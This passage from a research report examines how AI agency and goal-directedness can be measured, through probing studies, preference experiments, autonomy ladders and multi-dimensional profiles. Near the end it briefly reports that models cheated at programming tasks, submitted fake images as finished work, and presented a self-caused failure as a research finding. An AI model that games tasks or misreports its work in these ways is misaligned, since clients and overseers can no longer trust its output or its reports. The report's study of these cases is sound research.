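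These maps also help tell failure from lack of effort. If the network's map puts the goal in slightly the wrong place, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the wrong moves were right on the network's own map, ranging from 37% in mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the walker's errors came from a poor map and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

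The 58% figure is less impressive than it looks. In open space, two of the four moves usually bring the walker closer to any given cell, so nearly half of the wrong moves would count as correct on a map with the goal in a random place. The real grid also predicted the walker's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did, at about 87% against 82.5%. Comparing the decoded maps with deliberately scrambled ones would show how much the decoded maps explain.

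Another probe tried to predict the walker's next ten moves all at once. GPT-OSS-20B writes out some reasoning before it gives its answer, so the researchers compared activations from just before and just after this reasoning:

| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the cells | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe predicted the next five moves best before the model reasoned, when it got all five right 7.3% of the time. Guessing randomly among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a walker often continues in a straight line.

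Arghal and colleagues interpret these results as a shift from the general layout to the immediate move. That is plausible, since someone who has worked out a route needs to remember only the next turn. But the network may still have the layout, because the probes read activations at only the last few tokens, and the network can still use the text of the grid earlier in its context.

A probe can also recover information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers copied activations into the current run from another run in which the walker or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them into a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying them into every layer always did. The information that determines the move therefore seems to be spread across layers, and it is still unclear whether the network uses the part that the probes read.

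### Whether goals can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal workings. They think such measurements reflect only how well the system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen.

Some of their examples concern tests that provide no evidence. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that is desperate for cheese. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these problems as technical and suggest that comparing a system with its own capabilities might solve some of them. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, a maze without cheese makes R_capable equal to R_random, so the score becomes 0/0.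 That seems right, because nothing the mouse does in such a maze could show what it wants.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Likewise, the grid walker may be trying to reach the goal, to obey the prompt, or to give the answer a grader would approve. We can rule out some descriptions by experiment, such as offering the mouse bread, but others will always fit.

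The same is true of people. If a woman walks to the kitchen for tea, we may not know whether coffee would have made her just as happy, but we don't conclude that she is pursuing nothing. The objection shows that we can rarely state a goal exactly, but some descriptions are still better than others. The description "it always moves right", for example, is false of the walker.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measures assume a single agent in a passive world. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This limits what we can compute about a group of interacting tool loops. But they recognize that being unable to measure goal pursuit does not prove that it is absent.

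They raise two difficulties with looking inside a system to find its goals. Different systems may pursue the same goal in very different ways, so there may be no common internal sign of it. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate the first difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

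This experiment is weak evidence that a network's goal cannot be identified. Raw weights are hard to compare because two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order. Testing a network on a few examples from each task would also show which one it had learned.

Arghal and colleagues largely avoid the first difficulty because they read activations from one network and don't need a sign of goals that all systems share. Their probes help with part of the problem by showing what the walker may have got wrong about the grid, but they don't show that it wants to reach the goal. The researchers labelled the cell marked G the "goal", and a walker trying to avoid that cell would also need to represent the cell's location. The evidence that the walker pursues G still comes from its movements, so probing its activations can support a behavioural test but can't replace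 it.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave over time in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence. This would be a useful addition, but to tell whether a system persists, an observer still has to decide what it is persisting in.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

The experiments with blocks and grids test whether a model pursues a goal someone has just given it. Other studies test whether models have preferences of their own that persist across tasks. Such preferences could be purposes that belong to the model itself, not just to a character it plays.

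Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start the one they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger than the models in the block and grid experiments, though no longer the newest. In one experiment, for example, a model could choose to convert either 20 or 40 temperatures. In another, it could invent either 20 or 40 joke meanings for acronyms. For the same amount of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was not, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

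The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues argue that developers probably didn't train these preferences deliberately, since users often want help with tedious work. But people dislike tedium too, so the models may have learned to avoid it from human writing. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training.

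Preferences need to be reasonably consistent to guide action. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no favourite among the three. On questions from the website Quora, Wang and colleagues found fewer of these cycles in more capable models (correlation −0.67). The trend was much weaker on work tasks once they excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. They also cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which found only moderate consistency.

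Preferences can be consistent in one setting and still change in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked each question both by itself and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that treated one life in one region as worth two in another might treat it as worth five when writing for a different audience.

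In comparisons of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least. So greater capability may make a model more consistent within a setting without making it more consistent across settings. We would expect this if the model played a slightly different character in each setting. The broad order is more likely to belong to the model itself, because it holds across all the settings.

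### Whether a preference motivates a model

Even a stable preference is not necessarily a goal. Someone may always say she prefers opera to football but never go to either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for what they prefer. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings derived from these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices.

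They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text was the best. Other language models compared the texts without being told which outcome was at stake. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the comparisons would detect the difference.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Judges preferred the first text |
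|---|---|---|
| Prize that the model ranks high | Prize that it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | No urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize would fund something harmful | No prize mentioned | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences had no detectable effect on how well they wrote, although a direct request for effort had a large one. The prize did affect their writing, since they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful. So a preference ranking that predicts nearly all of a model's choices may have no effect on the quality of the model's work.

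Other evidence suggests that preferences can affect what models do over a longer task. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the 300-turn limit in 106 of its 850 runs. Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of a single text, and the results may differ because a preference has more influence on whether a model tries again in a tool loop than on how well it writes. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models.

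A model's choices in a questionnaire can also be a poor guide to how it acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict the results of their decisions in the last round of various games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

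An experiment could address these questions together by having a model build block towers and promising a larger charitable donation for a taller tower. Researchers could use Everitt and colleagues' method to estimate how tall a tower the model was able to build, and vary whether the money went to a charity the model ranked high or low. If the model measured the blocks more carefully when the money went to the charity it preferred, its preference would be working as a goal.

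## How graded scales of agency are built

Anyone grading agency has to decide what to measure and how to combine the results. A measure of goal pursuit alone would miss how independently a system runs. A system could use its abilities fully in pursuit of a goal and still have to ask a person before every move, while another could run unsupervised for months on a single fixed rule. Some scales are ladders, with a single sequence of levels. Others are profiles, with a separate score for each dimension, and some merge those scores into one number.

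### Ladders

One informal ladder, which appeared in an online discussion among AI safety researchers and was loosely inspired by Dennett, ranks the kinds of algorithm that can control behaviour:

1. The system responds in ways that worked for its ancestors, as when an animal swims toward warmth.
2. It repeats what has worked for itself, learning from rewards and penalties.
3. It copies what has worked for similar systems in similar situations.
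4. It imagines the results of several plans and follows the best one.
5. It learns from experience how to think, for instance how many plans to compare and when to rely on habit.
6. It improves its ways of thinking by copying those of others, or by imagining how a different way would turn out.

Each level takes more computation than the one below but can handle more situations. A system doesn't have to use its highest level all the time. For example, someone who can plan still brushes her teeth out of habit. The ladder therefore ranks a system by the most advanced algorithm it has, which may not be the one that produced a particular action.

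Dennett's own classification, which MacDermott and colleagues use, puts learning from others above planning, while this ladder puts it below. Both orders are defensible, because "learning from others" covers everything from copying a neighbour's movements to reading a book on decision theory. The ladder also includes imitation in planning, but a program that searches ahead using only the rules of a game may never have copied anyone. In the discussion, the ladder's author agreed with a reader that the sixth level should be split in two, since copying someone's way of thinking is much easier than improving it in imagination.

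Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank autonomy, which they define as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

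| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and calls on the system for help, such as a summary of a page |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the work, and asks for the user's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
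| 5 | Observer | The system works alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The two ladders can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. A float switch that starts a pump whenever water reaches a certain mark needs no user, so it ranks high on the autonomy ladder, but its fixed response puts it at the bottom of the algorithm ladder. A planning program that submits every move for approval is on the fourth level of the algorithm ladder but only the first level of the autonomy ladder.

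Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they do not claim to grade it. In their example, a system that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it does many calculations unsupervised. A system that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

They also propose a way to measure autonomy. A tester has the system attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually adds help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The least help needed determines the level. This doesn't quite measure autonomy as they define it, because the result depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a system designed to work alone succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. With a threshold of 80%, it would be at level 5 on the easy tasks and lower on the hard ones, although its design is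 the same.

Level numbers from different scales are not comparable, even when both scales are about autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026) reproduce several scales in *Defining AI Agents*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scale puts a system that needs approval for each action on the second of four levels, while Feng and colleagues would put it on the first of five. Morris and colleagues' scale has a "consultant" level, as Feng and colleagues' does, but the name refers to the AI, with the human in charge, rather than to the user.

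### Profiles

Dung doubts that a single sequence could rank every system, because one system may be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. He therefore describes each system by its position on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Chooses actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes |
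| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals its designers did not intend |
| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and helps | Acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
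| Intentionality | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them | No separate high level |

An example shows the difference between minimal and high goal-directedness. Suppose an animal can press a left lever, which gives it a food pellet with probability 0.8, or a right lever, which gives it juice with probability 0.5. If each reward is worth 10 to the animal, the expected values are 8 for the left lever and 5 for the right. An animal that acts from habit has learned only these two expected values, while a highly goal-directed animal represents the probability and value of each reward separately.

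Suppose the animal eats some pellets away from the levers and becomes ill, so that a pellet is worth nothing to it. The goal-directed animal can recalculate, getting 0 for the left lever and 5 for the right, and switch immediately. The habitual animal keeps pressing the left lever until further experience lowers the stored value of 8. Psychologists use such experiments, called outcome devaluation, to tell the two apart.

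Efficacy counts only what a system can affect without someone else's help. Dung therefore accepts that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has diminished agency even though she scores high on the other four dimensions. But if she dictates a book with her eyes, she is surely the one who writes it. Depending on a helper limits what she can do, but it is less clear that it makes her less of an agent.

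Dung holds that a system must have at least minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any other dimension. This is straightforward for planning and intentionality, since a plan has to be for achieving something. It is less obvious for autonomy and efficacy, since a robot that selected all its movements at random could still run unattended and knock over furniture. Dung argues that real independence from outside control requires having goals of one's own to pursue. One could instead say that the robot is independent without being an agent, but on either view it has no agency.

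A graded account can still begin with a yes-or-no question. Dung uses Dennett's test, which is whether attributing goals to a system makes it easier to predict or understand. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

### Comparing two profiles

Dung also gives a meaning to the statement that one system simply has more agency than another. System A has more agency than system B if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If aᵢ and bᵢ are their scores on dimension i, this means that

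aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one j

For example, a system with scores of 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1 has more agency than one with 2, 2, 1, 3 and 0. But if the second system's efficacy, the third score, rose from 1 to 3, neither would have more agency overall. The first would still be more goal-directed, and the second would be more efficacious.

The rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Suppose there were no ties, and A and B were equally likely to lead on each dimension, independently of the other dimensions. Each would have a (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 chance of leading on all five, so the rule would rank only one pair in sixteen. In practice it would probably rank more, because the dimensions are related. A system that learns well is likely to do better on both autonomy and planning.

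The choice of dimensions also affects which comparisons are possible. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It draws up "agentic profiles" for AI systems ranging from narrow assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose ones, to help people govern them.

Two of these dimensions share their names with Dung's, but the same name can mean different things. According to Lassiter and Bent's summary, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy by how much of its work a system can do without oversight, using levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. Dung grades it by whether the system starts its own behaviour and how much it learns.

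Dung's account has no counterpart to generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade from mastery of a single task to mastery of the full range of human cognitive tasks. Generality matters to regulators because a system that can do more can cause more kinds of harm, but it seems to measure ability more than agency. A spider does only a few things, yet it would be odd to say that being able to play chess would make it more of an agent. Lassiter and Bent also object that the levels depend on an undefined notion of "mastering" a task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, in turn, has no dimension for acting on reasons, which many philosophers regard as the core of agency.

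Goal complexity is a more natural part of agency. Its lowest level is pursuing a single goal directly, and its highest includes generating new goals and interpreting vague ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link these levels to classes of computational problems. Simpler goals typically correspond to problems in the class P, which computers can solve in time that grows moderately with problem size. More complex goals often correspond to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

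This correspondence is loose at best. Filling in an enormous sudoku grid is a single goal, yet sudoku, when generalized to grids of any size, is among the hardest problems in NP. Cooking dinner for six involves many subgoals that the cook has to complete in the right order, but none of them is hard in this sense.

### Composite scores

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has agent-like characteristics, and avoids "agency" because of its philosophical associations. "Agenticness" sounds like the name of a single number, which a regulator may want when deciding which systems to inspect first.

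On this proposal, a system must meet three requirements to count as an agent at all: it must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of its environment between interactions. These requirements are much stricter than Dung's. They exclude any system that only reacts, no matter how reliably it reaches its goal.

If a system passes, Bent then rates it as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. On temporal coherence, for instance, a smart home system that remembers recent settings is at the threshold level. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences across conversations is intermediate, and a research system that connects new results with failures from months ago is advanced. Bent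 does not combine these levels into a single score, so a system's agenticness is a profile of five levels.

Lassiter and Bent later collected existing measures for each of the five dimensions. They do not combine them either, and their collection shows how hard it would be to do so. One measure of navigation gives each run a score of

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 if the system reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path it took. A walker that takes 20 steps when 15 would do scores 0.75. Another measure is the number of tokens a system uses for each task it completes, with an allowance for tool calls. Here a lower number is better and there is no maximum, so before averaging the two measures someone would have to decide how many tokens are as bad as a detour of five steps.

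Averaging every measure in the collection would also count some of them twice. For example, Lassiter and Bent list the token measure under goal-directed behaviour as well as under learning and adaptation. This measure probably doesn't belong in a score for agency, because doing the same work with half the tokens makes a system cheaper to run without making it more of an agent.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, do propose a true composite, the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT). Evaluators give a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

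- **Purpose (P):** it keeps to a stable goal.
- **Foresight (F):** it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- **Volition (V):** it starts actions that nobody prompted.
- **Temporal commitment (T):** it keeps pursuing its goal over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence (C):** its actions and explanations fit together.

The overall score is the average:

FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

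A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 begin at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want the levels to guide how closely people supervise a system, and they don't claim that a high score shows real intentions. They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation.

### How the weights can reverse the order

The formula gives all five dimensions the same weight, and different weights can change which system scores higher. The scores in this table are invented. System A rarely starts anything but is good at pursuing the goals it is given, while system B constantly starts projects and sticks to them without much foresight.

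| | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Commitment | Coherence | Average | Average with volition counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| System B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, A is at level 3 and B is at level 2. If we count volition twice, they swap levels.

We can also work out exactly where the order reverses. Let volition have weight w and let the other four dimensions share the remaining weight equally. On those four dimensions, A's leads over B are 2, 1, −1 and 2, which add up to 4. On volition, A is 3 points behind. Its overall lead is therefore

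(1 − w)/4 × 4 − 3w = 1 − 4w

A scores higher than B if w is less than a quarter, and lower if w is more. Equal weighting sets w at a fifth. Someone who thinks starting one's own actions is central to agency could easily set it at a third, and the scores are no reason to prefer either value.

The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. The step from 3 to 4 in volition may be a much bigger change than the step from 0 to 1. If we labelled the top level of volition 6 instead of 4, B's average would rise to 3.2 and B would overtake A even with equal weights.

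Dung's rule avoids both problems. If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it has the higher weighted average for any positive weights. If each system leads on some dimension, we can put either one first by giving enough weight to a dimension where it leads. The rule therefore ranks exactly those pairs whose order does not depend on the weights. Relabelling the levels does not change the ranking either, because the rule uses only their order within each dimension.

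An average also lets high scores on some dimensions make up for a zero on another. A system with a purpose score of 0, meaning that it has no goal, and the maximum on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3. Perhaps no real system could have those scores, but the formula allows them. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give such a system a zero, consistent with Dung's view that agency requires a goal.

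A composite is easier to defend when it serves a definite purpose. A regulator worried about systems that start unrequested tasks has reason to weight volition heavily. The composite would then measure how much supervision a system needs, and a regulator with different worries could reasonably rank the same systems differently. Even for supervision, some of Chiappetta and Mahari's most useful advice depends on the separate scores. They suggest that developers might restrict long unsupervised runs when a system has high volition and commitment but limited foresight. System B fits this description, but its average of 2.8 doesn't show that.

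### Agency as something people grant

All these scales assume that a system has some amount of agency, or of its components, that researchers can find. Timaite and Castelle reject this assumption in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another in social life, and that the same entity can have it for one observer and lack it for another. They cite an experiment in which only some of the people who talked to a chatbot treated it as an agent. They also quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

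Timaite and Castelle adopt a theory in which agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise and blame, having the right to do certain things, and having duties. They looked for both in six definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s. All six included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

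They also worry that a company may be able to shift the blame for accidents to its product by persuading the public that the product is an agent of growing power. They would prefer regulators to decide which systems people may treat as accountable and in what circumstances, as California has done by granting and withdrawing permission for self-driving cars.

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, also care about responsibility, but they conclude that we need degrees of agency to assign it. If a car on autopilot has an accident, we have to know which decisions the car made, and how well it could make them in that situation, to decide how much to blame the driver and the developers. A car may cope well on a motorway but badly in a crowded city, where it has to know local customs, such as how close it can come to the pavement when an ambulance needs to pass, that differ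 between Lisbon and San Francisco. A yes-or-no test based on adult human psychology would probably show only that the car is not an agent, which doesn't help us decide who was at fault.

Symons and Abumusab argue that a chatbot has at least a minimal social agency, because it is a distinguishable partner in a conversation and adjusts its contributions according to built-in rules. They take their conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues but apply them more loosely, accepting rules that come from a developer rather than from the system's own need to sustain itself. They still set a threshold for agency, but it is much lower than that of the philosophers they criticize.

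Timaite and Castelle object that Symons and Abumusab, despite their attention to context, still treat agency as something an individual has. They criticize Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting definitions from AI research along with the assumptions behind them.

A defender of profiles can accept part of this criticism. Ahearn's remark applies most strongly to composite scores, which treat agency as one quantity. Dung does not assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. He also allows a purely practical reading of his account, on which the dimensions are useful for comparing systems but need not capture what agency really is. On that reading, a profile could simply be a list of facts for people to consider before they hold a system accountable. California's regulators, for example, presumably needed to know how the cars behaved in traffic before deciding whether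 to allow them on the road.

Dung would resist the further claim that agency depends on what people ascribe. He sets aside research on when people see AI systems as agents, because superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence people's judgments. If a developer gave a chatbot a friendly face, more users might treat it as an agent, but it would not plan any further ahead. Like Dennett, he regards goal-directedness as an objective pattern in behaviour.

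Timaite and Castelle are right that much of what these scales measure depends on a system's surroundings. A company can raise a system's efficacy by giving it a password, without changing anything inside it. But depending on surroundings is different from depending on what people think. Once the system has the password and can delete the files it protects, it can do so whether or not anyone considers it an agent.

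Accountability is different because a system can have duties only where people recognize them. A profile could include accountability as another dimension, but to score it, researchers would have to study the people around the system as well as the system itself.

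## Where chatbots and simulated agents fall on the scale

The five dimensions of Dung's profile apply to all the test cases, from the thermostat to the tool loop, and Dung has already rated several similar systems.

In his view, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because, like a television, it does nothing until someone activates it. A language model without additions also lacks efficacy, because it only outputs text and a person has to act on it. Video game characters rank higher on both. They start their own behaviour, but their efficacy is low because they affect only a virtual world.

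Dung considers both chess engines and large language models at least minimally goal-directed. He thinks the language models' goal is to predict text accurately. janus's argument about pretraining gives us reason to doubt this, and helpfulness is a better candidate for the goal of a chatbot that has gone through post-training. Dung adds that a chatbot is severely limited as a long-term planner if it can't carry knowledge from one conversation into the next.

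### Scores for the five systems

Dung does not rate thermostats or boids, and the scores in this table are this report's own judgements. "Moderate" means that a system falls between his minimal and high levels, or that it meets the high standard in only one narrow respect.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate | None | None |
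| Boid | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | None | None |
| Planning grid walker | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Chatbot answering one message | Moderate | None | None | Moderate | Minimal |
| Language model in a tool loop | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High | Minimal |

The thermostat brings the room back to the set temperature in any weather, which is enough to count as having a minimal goal. It runs unattended but doesn't learn. Its efficacy is harder to score because it changes the temperature of a real room without anyone's help, which literally meets Dung's description of high efficacy, but it can only switch one appliance on and off.

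The boid has almost no goal-directedness. It rejoins its neighbours after passing an obstacle, but does not search for them once they are out of range. Like Dung's game characters, it moves without a prompt and affects only a virtual world. It does not plan, because it calculates only its next acceleration.

The grid walker keeps separate records of where its target is and where each move leads. If someone moves the target, it works out a new route immediately, much as a goal-directed animal switches levers as soon as it stops wanting the food the first one delivers. Dung treats this as the mark of high goal-directedness, but the walker gets a moderate score because it only ever has one kind of goal.

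The walker's planning score depends on how we read one of Dung's conditions. He counts sensitivity to useful means as planning only if the system learned it, and a programmer wrote the walker's search procedure. A strict reading would therefore give a planning score of zero even to a program built only to plan. But the walker finds the gap in the wall that leads to the target on each new map, without being programmed with its location, and that seems enough for a minimal score.

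A chatbot can also change its behaviour when the value of an outcome changes. If a user asks for a dinner menu and mentions that one guest can't eat nuts, it will normally leave out the walnut cake without further training. It is unclear whether the network does this by calculating the value of each outcome, so its goal-directedness is moderate rather than high. It gets no credit for autonomy or efficacy, for Dung's reasons. Someone who thinks needing a prompt matters little might raise the autonomy score, since nearly everything a chatbot does depends on learning, but Dung counts learning only in systems that already start their own behaviour.

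The chatbot does better on planning. It learned in training to work through long arguments in which an early step is useful only because of a later one. But it can carry out a plan only until its reply ends, so if it writes a twelve-week running schedule, the user has to carry it out.

### The least certain score

The intentionality column is the least certain for both language-model systems. Intentionality includes having beliefs. Dung adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account, on which a system has beliefs if it holds information about objects and their properties, can combine this information with other information and with different goals, and adjusts it in light of new evidence.

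A chatbot meets these conditions fairly well. If a user tells it that the 7:15 train is cancelled, it can use that information to suggest another way to get to work or draft an apology to the user's manager. It will usually stop relying on that information if the user later says the train is running.

Dung also requires the ability to reflect on reasons, and it is more doubtful that chatbots have it. A chatbot can list reasons for an answer and withdraw one that a user criticizes. But the reasons it lists may not be the ones that produced the answer, and it may withdraw a good reason because a mistaken user insists. Dung's examples of minimal intentionality are humans and perhaps intelligent animals, so "minimal" is a generous score for a chatbot, and "none" would be about as easy to defend.

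### What tools and memory have added

Dung's efficacy rating applies to unaugmented language models. Developers have since connected language models to many tools. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry, from the period of GPT-5.1, describes an OpenAI product that returns text and images and then waits for instructions. The entry rates it at level 1 to 2 on an autonomy scale similar to that of Feng and colleagues. The product could also search the internet and store memories, so it was more than a chatbot that answers a single message.

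The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates the product, which OpenAI released in July 2025, at level 2 to 4. It operates a web browser and a command line on a remote computer, and can book appointments. If it asks the user a question and gets no answer, it can sometimes continue without one. It still needs the user for certain steps, such as paying for items in a shopping cart.

Newer models do this kind of work better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms and updates customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

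The loop's efficacy is only moderate because most of what it can change is digital and people still supervise many of the important steps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on a robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version, but the robots were simulated.

Memory makes longer plans possible. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes an experiment with Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck over many fights and an early choice of card may not matter until much later. Giving Claude Fable 5 files for notes improved its play three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8, an older model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, the best models were winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win.

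Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can also work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand other copies or models. The score is high mainly because the model can plan over days, although people plan over years.

The loop's autonomy is moderate because a user normally sets the task, but the loop chooses most of the steps and relies heavily on learning. A high score would require goals that its designers did not intend. The OpenAI models that learned to cheat at programming tasks arguably developed such a goal, but that is weak evidence for giving every loop a high score.

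### Why success at a task is not a score for agency

Paid work provides some of the best evidence of how much a loop can do by itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI system receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

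In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in mid-2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These percentages depend heavily on skill, so they don't measure degrees of agency. Someone who has never used 3D modelling software would fail many of the projects but would be no less of an agent. The newer model scored more than twice as high as the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%. Its agency probably didn't also double, and both versions might well get the same scores on Dung's dimensions.

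The percentages also depend on the software, time and money each model is given. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the mid-2026 tests combined newer models with stronger supporting software. Each system had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A second AI system criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. 新智元 reports a budget of up to $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Part of the improvement since 2025 therefore comes from the whole setup, not just the models.

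A failed project can be evidence of agency. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model file and inspecting the shape. The work was unacceptable, but producing convincing fakes is hard to explain without some goal, such as getting the work accepted. A random collection of files would also have failed, but without giving any evidence of a goal.

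Success is more informative than failure. A loop that completes a varied set of projects that would each take a professional a day or more has almost certainly kept to a goal through many steps. A loop that fails may also have kept to its goal, but lacked a skill, run out of money or misunderstood the client. The index excludes projects that require interaction with people, so it provides little evidence of how a loop copes when a client changes her mind halfway through.

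Tests that give partial credit have a similar limitation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a token limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

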